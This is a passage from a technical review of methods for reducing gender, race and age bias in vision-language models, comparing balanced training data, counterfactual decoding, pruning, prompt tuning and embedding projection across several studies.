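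Balancing the data improved CLIP's classification but made its retrieval worse, and the researchers traced both changes to the number of people in the data. Balancing removed about a quarter of the "adult" labels that an object detector had found in the images. Most images in ImageNet, a classification benchmark, have labels unrelated to people, whereas about 40% of the images in COCO, a retrieval benchmark, have captions that mention people. When the researchers removed images of people at random instead of balancing the data, classification also improved and retrieval also got worse.

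Performance did not drop in the SigLIP experiment. With balanced data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model ranked the correct COCO caption in its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. Ghate and Slaughter found that CLIP models that perform better are often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The SigLIP result suggests that better performance doesn't have to come with more bias, at least when developers both balance the data and remove badly matched captions.

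Balancing also had no significant effect on how well the models in the main experiment recognized gender. The models therefore became less biased without losing this ability, which would have been an easy but less useful way to improve the scores.

### What this predicts for balanced fine-tuning

The stereotypes Cheng and colleagues want to remove, such as the link between women and nursing, are association biases. The CLIP results suggest that a short fine-tune on balanced data will leave some of them in place simply because it is short. This explanation doesn't depend on how the loss weights the images.

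Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs, without weighting the loss, and association bias still fell as the share of balanced data grew. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Cheng and colleagues' claim but compatible with the weak form, since weights could make the same correction faster. The CLIP study didn't compare loss weights with discarding, but its scale gives a reason to expect weights to matter. A model that sees billions of pairs only a few times can't fit them all, so the effect of the weights may never fade as Byrd and Lipton found it did in long training runs.

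The numbers from CLIP don't carry over to MLLMs, however. The shortest balanced stage contained 100 million pairs, about 2,000 times the number of training images in CMSC. Yet fine-tuning on CMSC removed much of LLaVA-7B's measured bias, when it should have had almost no effect if association bias depended only on the balanced share of all the data a model has ever seen.

CMSC is probably more effective per image because every picture shows a person who illustrates one of 18 concepts, while many web images show no people. The learning rates and starting points also differ. The order in which the biases fade may carry over to MLLMs, with an overall preference for one group disappearing before specific stereotypes do. Researchers could test this by measuring both biases at regular intervals during a long balanced fine-tune of an MLLM. If training time is the main limit, association bias should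 keep falling well after representation bias has levelled off.

### Later work on image encoders

Adding more unbalanced data doesn't remove either bias. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models of three sizes on one, ten and a hundred billion different pairs. All nine models matched between 83% and 88% of random ImageNet pictures to "male" rather than "female". Association bias, measured by matching FairFace photographs to labels such as "nurse" or "doctor", didn't fall with more data either.

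Making models larger doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test with one misleading attribute and only 0.05 on a test with several. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to performance on the worst-off group. The tests include misleading correlations unrelated to social groups.

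Google has since used the balancing method in SigLIP 2, an encoder intended partly for MLLMs. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a representation bias of 7.3%, compared with 35.5% for the original SigLIP of the same size. The original matched 85.5% of random images with "men", while a bias of 7.3% corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and a different mix of data. The paper gives no figure for association bias, though the balancing was meant to reduce that too.

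### Whether a fairer encoder makes a fairer MLLM

An encoder's bias might matter less once a language model interprets its output. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP encoders with similar accuracy but different levels of bias to the same language model, Phi-3. They trained only the connector and tested whether more biased encoders produced more biased MLLMs. None of their 28 comparisons showed a significant correlation, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

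With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested image captions and answers to general questions, where occupational stereotypes may not show up. Still, a strong and consistent link would probably have appeared in at least some of the 28 comparisons.

Ramos and colleagues think the differences disappear because every connector learns to translate images into the same language model's input format. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the small remaining differences could still affect bias. When people use an encoder directly, without retraining, its biases do seem to matter. *From Global to Local* cites *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language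 Models* (2025) as showing that they carry over into tasks such as image search.

The same study found that an encoder's bias depends heavily on the test images. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole collection of photographs was the most biased of all 29 models on the collection's photographs with guitars. Association bias scores, such as those for SigLIP, may therefore change considerably with a different set of photographs.

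MLLMs can also become biased toward one gender after the image has left the encoder. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four MLLMs more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. Three of the models almost always used neutral words when asked to describe the pictures, but all four usually answered "male" when forced to guess. They answered "male" for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women.

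This is representation bias, but the answers also show associations between gender and occupation. Qwen2-VL predicted "female" for 67% of the nurses and none of the firefighters. The associations don't always follow the stereotype, since the model predicted "female" equally often (37%) for pilots and librarians.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then compared the models' internal values for parts of each image with the vectors for words such as "father" and "mother". For some occupations, including babysitters, the internal values leaned female although the models usually answered "male". Averaged over the models, the female signal peaked in the middle or later layers and weakened before the output, while the male signal kept growing. The method is fairly new, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.52) with those of a separately trained gender classifier. If the finding is right, balancing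 the encoder's training data wouldn't remove the preference for "male", because it arises in the language model. Fine-tuning the whole MLLM, as Cheng and colleagues did, can at least change those layers.

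## How balanced fine-tuning compares with other methods in recent models

Most comparisons between direct fine-tuning and CSD come from Cheng and colleagues, who designed CSD. Other researchers have trained vision-language models on balanced or counterfactual images, and one group has rerun both methods on a newer model. Many other methods don't use balanced training data, and their developers have rarely compared them with methods that do.

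### Training on SocialCounterfactuals

Howard and colleagues ran an early test in the paper that introduced SocialCounterfactuals. They fine-tuned CLIP and two similar models, ALIP and FLAVA, on images of 80% of the occupations and tested them on the other 20%. For each test occupation, they gave the model a neutral caption such as "A photo of a doctor", had it pick the 12 best-matching images and calculated MaxSkew. Race and gender together make 12 groups, so a fair selection would have one image from each.

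MaxSkew fell in all nine tests, which covered three models and three pairs of attributes. For race and gender, CLIP's score fell from 1.02 to 0.77, which means the most favoured group went from about 2.8 to 2.2 times its fair share. The test occupations weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the models can't simply have memorized the answers.

Twelve images is a very small selection, though. Picking 12 at random from a large balanced pool would usually give some group two or three of them, and the average MaxSkew would be about 1.02, the same as CLIP's score before training. That score is therefore not evidence of bias. After training, CLIP did better than chance, but it could have done so by picking images from the same counterfactual set, since each set has one image per group. That would help less with ordinary photographs. ALIP's result is easier to interpret because its score started well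 above chance, at 1.40, and fell to 1.16.

The improvement on real photographs was small. CLIP's MaxSkew fell from 0.27 to 0.22 on VisoGender, a collection of 690 pictures of people at work, and from 0.32 to 0.28 on another collection, PATA. The most favoured group in PATA went from 38% to 33% above its fair share.

Fine-tuning reduced some of CLIP's general ability. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.3% to 55.4%. It became about two points better at finding the right caption for a picture and two points worse at finding the right picture for a caption. Howard and colleagues hadn't adjusted the training to protect accuracy, so lighter fine-tuning might have reduced it less. They didn't compare fine-tuning with any other debiasing method.

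### Fine-tuning against pruning and prompts

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues compared full tuning and LoRA with three other ways of reducing gender bias:

- Prompt engineering adds an instruction not to judge people by race, gender or appearance.
- Prompt tuning trains 20 artificial tokens that go in front of every question and leaves the model itself unchanged.
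- Pruning deletes parts of the language model that matter a lot for the bias score but little for MME, a general benchmark.

For pruning, they estimated the importance of a weight *w* as

$$I(w) = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\, w\right|$$

which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They calculated this once for the bias loss and once for the MME loss, subtracted the first from the second, and deleted the parts with the lowest results.

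These are averages over five models. The bias columns give the share of traits, skills and occupations for which a model treated men and women significantly differently.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 86% | 48% | 56% | 0.60 | 1,774 | 0.50 |
| Prompt engineering | 80% | 40% | 41% | 0.53 | 1,728 | 0.48 |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | 0.24 | 762 | 0.39 |
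| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | 0.38 | 1,474 | 0.40 |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 0.54 | 1,532 | 0.47 |
| Full tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 0.45 | 1,470 | 0.43 |

LoRA lowered the MMBench score about as much as an added instruction did, but removed much more bias in traits and skills. Pruning 10% of the language model left about as much trait bias as LoRA and damaged general performance far more. Pruning more didn't reliably reduce bias, since all three bias scores were higher at 20% than at 10%. Prompt tuning had by far the lowest bias, but it also cut the MMBench and MME scores by more than half.

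The training objective helps explain why such a damaged model could look so fair. All the methods except prompt engineering minimized the same loss, which is lowest when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5. A model could reach that minimum while ignoring both the picture and the question.

The loss also sets the target probability of "unsure" to zero, although "unsure" was the third option and the only justified answer to a question such as whether a stranger is greedy. Girrbach and colleagues chose this target because the models rarely gave "unsure" a high probability, and because pushing "yes" and "no" down might have taught them to stop following the prompt. In the examples they show, the tuned models spread their probability more evenly over all three options. The models had learned to be equally noncommittal about everyone, which is fairer than before but not the same as recognizing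 that a photograph doesn't contain the answer.

InternVL2-8B, the strongest and most biased of the five models, benefited the most from fine-tuning, which halved its trait bias and removed nearly all the significant differences in skills and occupations. These results favour fine-tuning over pruning and prompts, but none of the methods was direct fine-tuning.

### An independent rerun of direct fine-tuning and CSD

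*Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* includes the most direct outside test of Cheng and colleagues' claim. The paper compares direct fine-tuning with CSD on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both interpret and generate images, using 34,197 of CMSC's training images. Both methods updated all the layers of the language model and ran for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate. The scores below are the average absolute value of Skew on 2,000 CMSC test images.

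| Method | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| CSD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to disregard gender, race and age | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| OmniDebias (fine-tuned) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Direct fine-tuning removed more than 80% of the measured gender and race bias, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. CSD did better on all three attributes, as the weak form predicts, but direct fine-tuning had left little gender or race bias to remove.

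The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CSD's weights. The direct fine-tuning run also trained Janus to write text and generate images, while the CSD run trained it only to label images. Some of CSD's lead could come from this narrower training. No runs were repeated, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

Age is the exception, since direct fine-tuning made age bias slightly worse. CMSC's flawed prompts for old people could explain part of this but not all of it, because adding one instruction cut the age score to 0.20 on the same test images. A second, shorter instruction asking the model to be fair raised the score to 0.45, so the result depends heavily on the instruction's wording.

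The very low scores for gender and race probably mean that Janus learned to recognize the concepts. With 2,000 test images and 18 concepts, each combination of race and concept has only about 16 images, and a single extra label changes its Skew by about 0.06. An average of 0.03 therefore means that the model's counts matched the true counts almost exactly. Janus could still rely on stereotypes when pictures are less clear.

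Janus's other outputs offer some evidence that the stereotypes remained after CSD. Janus uses the same layers to write text and generate images, so weakening an association in those layers might have made its other outputs fairer too. But its written descriptions of people differed by gender, race and age as much as before, and the pictures it generated for neutral prompts became slightly less balanced. On a scale where 1 is perfect balance, the gender score fell from 0.25 to 0.23 and the race score from 0.24 to 0.22. Direct fine-tuning, which included image generation, raised them to 0.32 and 0.31.

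OmniDebias, the paper's proposed method, tries to remove the association itself. It compares the model's internal values for pairs such as "male CEO" and "female CEO", or "male nurse" and "female nurse". It treats the average difference across pairs as ordinary knowledge about gender and deviations from it as stereotype, then suppresses the main directions of those deviations. OmniDebias was much less effective than balanced data at reducing gender and race bias on CMSC, but it reduced measured bias in all the paper's tests, including text and image generation. It also doesn't need correct concept labels.

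Neither fine-tuning method did much harm to the fluency of the model's descriptions or to how well they match the pictures. The paper doesn't report general benchmarks such as MMBench, so the full extent of the harm to the model's abilities is unknown.

### Combining answers over counterfactual inputs

Bias can also be reduced while a model is answering, without any change to its weights. In counterfactual ensemble decoding (CED), the model processes a picture as if the person belonged to each group in turn, and the method combines the resulting answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, describe it in these steps:

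1. Take 1,000 photographs of each group and train linear classifiers to tell the groups apart from the model's internal image vectors. Each classifier provides a direction in vector space, for example from "man" to "woman".
2. For a new photograph, shift the image vectors along this direction, away from the person's apparent group. This creates a counterfactual version without editing the picture.
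3. Run the language model on both versions. For each new token, find the middle or late layer where their predictions differ most.
4. Combine the token scores of the two versions at that layer and choose the next token from the result.

The combination gives more weight to the version that is less uncertain about a token. If the original version gives a token the probability *p*, its uncertainty is *u* = −*p* ln *p*, and its weight is

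$$w = \frac{e^{-\gamma u}}{e^{-\gamma u} + e^{-\gamma \hat{u}}}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the uncertainty of the shifted version and γ is normally 1. The shifted version gets the remaining weight.

Suppose a model has to choose between "secretary" and "lawyer" for a photograph of a woman in an office. It gives "secretary" 90% with the original vectors and 60% with the shifted ones. The uncertainties for "secretary" are 0.09 and 0.31, so the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. For "lawyer" they are 0.53 and 0.47. Using log-probabilities as the scores, the combined results are

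$$\text{secretary: } 0.55\ln 0.9 + 0.45\ln 0.6 = -0.29$$

$$\text{lawyer: } 0.53\ln 0.1 + 0.47\ln 0.4 = -1.66$$

Converting these back to probabilities gives "secretary" about 80%.

If the shift works perfectly, a man in the same scene gets 60% for "secretary" from his original vectors and 90% from his shifted vectors. Combining the same two predictions again gives 80%, so the gap between the man and the woman disappears. The model can still use the desk and the paperwork to choose an answer. In this respect CED is better than a loss that pushes every answer towards 50%, but it depends on how well the shift imitates a real change of gender.

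In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a model gave the correct option a probability of 94% for a picture of a legal secretary and 77% for the gender-swapped picture. With CED, the probabilities were 76% and 82%, so the gap shrank from 16 points to 7 and reversed. They also tried asking the model to explain possible biases in the options before answering. That reduced the gap to 10 points, but it made the model wrong about both pictures, with the probability of the correct answer falling to 16% for one and 6% for the other.

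They tested CED on the ten most biased pairs of occupations in GenderBias-VL, a benchmark of synthetic pictures and their gender-swapped versions:

| Model | Bias, original | Bias, CED | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CED | MMBench, original | MMBench, CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 7.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 4.1 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 |

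CED reduced bias by 44 to 74% in these models, and only Qwen3-VL lost much accuracy. On real photographs, it reduced a measure of racial stereotyping by 48% on average, and the difference in stereotyped words between descriptions of men and women by 38%.

These results may make CED look somewhat better than it is, because Xiao and colleagues chose the strength of the shift for each model and dataset using a tenth of the test data, while the competing methods kept their original settings. All four competing methods, like CED, work at answering time. Xiao and colleagues dismiss fine-tuning on rebalanced data as too resource-intensive and don't test it, although LLaVA-1.5 would have allowed a direct comparison with CMSC. CED also needs extra computation, since the language model has to process every answer once per group. In their experiments this takes two passes for gender and four for race,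 whereas a fine-tuned model needs only one.

### Removing group information from embeddings

Another family of methods edits the vectors that CLIP-like models produce. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, train a linear classifier to predict gender from an image's vector, remove the direction that the classifier uses, and repeat the process on what remains. If the rows of *U* are the removed directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, an image vector *x* becomes

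$$x' = x\,(I - U^{\top}U)$$

They then add back a neutral value along the removed directions, using the same value for every image. They calculate this value from images whose group was hard for a separate classifier to predict.

Zhao and colleagues found that gender was spread over many directions in CLIP's vectors. A linear classifier could identify gender from the vectors for FairFace photographs with 95% accuracy. This fell to 93% after they removed one direction, 68% after five and 59% after ten. But the directions for different attributes overlap. Removing ten directions for age also reduced accuracy on gender to 55%, and accuracy on race from 71% to 31%. Removing one attribute thoroughly can therefore destroy information that the method was supposed to keep.

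The practical tests used five directions. On photographs of people in 52 occupations, the gap between groups fell by 14 to 16% in three models, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The reported gaps of 10 to 12 points can't come from the printed formula, which has a maximum of 3.8 points with 52 occupations. The text describes differences in accuracy within each occupation, so the scores probably measure those. The method's lead over its closest competitor was at most 0.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.8, so this test doesn't show that the method is better.

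Removing group information from a prompt's vector is unhelpful when the user has asked for that information, for example by asking an image generator for a "male doctor". *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on five difficult prompts that named a gender. The generator drew the requested gender 75% of the time without modification, but only 53% of the time with Orth-Proj, an earlier method that fully projects out the vectors of gendered prompts.

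Their own method removes only part of the gender component, which they find by comparing prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor". Removing all of it would be the fairest option but would distort the vector most. Their formula chooses a point in between, where the fraction of the gender component that remains equals the fraction of the maximum distortion that the vector suffers. If the gender component is small to begin with, the solution is always

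$$\frac{3-\sqrt{5}}{2} \approx 0.38$$

The method therefore keeps a little over a third of the gender component, however biased the prompt is. With this setting, Stable Diffusion drew the requested gender 75% of the time, almost as often as before. For neutral prompts, the average share of the more common gender fell from about 84% to about 78%. Removing the component entirely gave nearly the same split, so most of the imbalance remained either way.

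Lian and colleagues found no consistent advantage for methods that use images with group labels. They suggest this is partly because several of those methods learn from close-up faces, while many of the test images show whole bodies in varied scenes. The same mismatch could limit fine-tuning on a narrow balanced dataset. But neither their study nor Zhao and colleagues' includes a model fine-tuned on balanced images with the ordinary loss. The methods in both studies also edit embeddings, so the results may not apply to an MLLM's written answers.

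### Comparisons in text-only models

*Fairness Mediator* (2025) compares balanced data with an alternative more directly, though in text-only models. It tests a method that adjusts a model's internal values while it answers against baselines that include counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on copies of its text with the groups swapped. On questions about age, physical appearance and religion, data augmentation reduced bias in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by 46% when the text contained the answer and by 64% when it didn't. The internal adjustment reduced it by 66% and 86%, respectively. Balanced data again removed a substantial part of the bias and was the second-best method tested.

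Another possibility is preference training, which rewards some of a model's own answers over others instead of showing it one correct answer. *BiasGRPO* (2026) applies a version called group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A separate model trained to detect bias provides the scores. The paper finds that this works better for bias than two older techniques, direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization. The comparison covers only text and only preference methods, so it doesn't show whether preference training would beat balanced data in an MLLM. The result also depends on the scoring model, which could have its own biases.

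### A case from medicine

*FairLLaVA* (2026) applies fairness training to a medical assistant that writes radiology reports. It combines a seven-billion-parameter language model with an image encoder trained on more than 15 million biomedical images and captions. The paper uses equity-scaled scores, which go up when reports are better overall and down when their quality differs between groups. This table compares it with LLaVA-Rad, an existing radiology model, on two measures of clinical content:

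| Equity-scaled score | Model | Race | Age group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | LLaVA-Rad | 4.1 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| RadGraph-F1 | FairLLaVA | 6.3 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| GREEN | LLaVA-Rad | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| GREEN | FairLLaVA | 3.1 | 2.8 | 12.3 |

FairLLaVA did better on five of these six scores and had the best result on seven of the paper's twelve. But a higher equity-scaled score can come from better reports for everyone, smaller gaps between groups, or both. Some of the improvement may also come from differences between the two models unrelated to fairness training.

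The case also doesn't test balanced data. According to *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, methods of this kind reduce the information about a person's group in the model's internal representations. Losing that information is a particular risk in medicine, where a patient's age or sex can change what a finding means. An equity-scaled score alone can't show whether the gaps narrowed because the worst-served patients got better reports or because other patients got worse ones.

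### Whether larger models are less biased

The choice between these methods would matter less if bias faded as models grew. Sarridis and colleagues' comparison of CLIP-like models included one test with a social attribute, in which the models had to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs of men and women. Across all the models, larger ones tended to have better worst-group accuracy on this test.

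Larger models often have better training data too, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger models' ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher on average, and it was higher in 25 of the 26 comparisons. Their worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 0.6 points lower on average, and it was higher in only 10. A drop that small is closer to no effect than to harm, but the results don't support the idea that increasing model size solves the problem.

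Results from the other bias test, which involves cars in misleading surroundings, suggest a reason. Model size was most closely related to accuracy when the background and nearby objects matched the type of car (a correlation of 0.52) and least when both conflicted with it (0.16). Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context suggests the right answer.

Better training data also helped less with gender than with cars. On the car test, models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of roughly two billion images averaged 79% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. On the celebrity photographs, the averages were almost identical, at 78.0% and 77.7%.

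None of these models has more than 3.6 billion parameters or writes answers with a large language model. Among the 22 MLLMs that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the newest and most capable tended to have the most occupational gender bias. Three of the InternVL2 models treated men and women significantly differently for more than 80% of occupations, while most models in the older LLaVA-1.5 family did so for fewer than 40%. The language model also seemed to matter. Within the LLaVA-1.6 family, the two versions built on Vicuna were among the least biased of the 22, while a larger version built on a different language model showed significant bias for 80% of occupations.

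Newer models aren't consistently less biased either. In Xiao and colleagues' tests without debiasing, Qwen3-VL was less biased than the much older LLaVA-1.5 when it chose between occupations, but it used more gender-stereotyped words when it described photographs.
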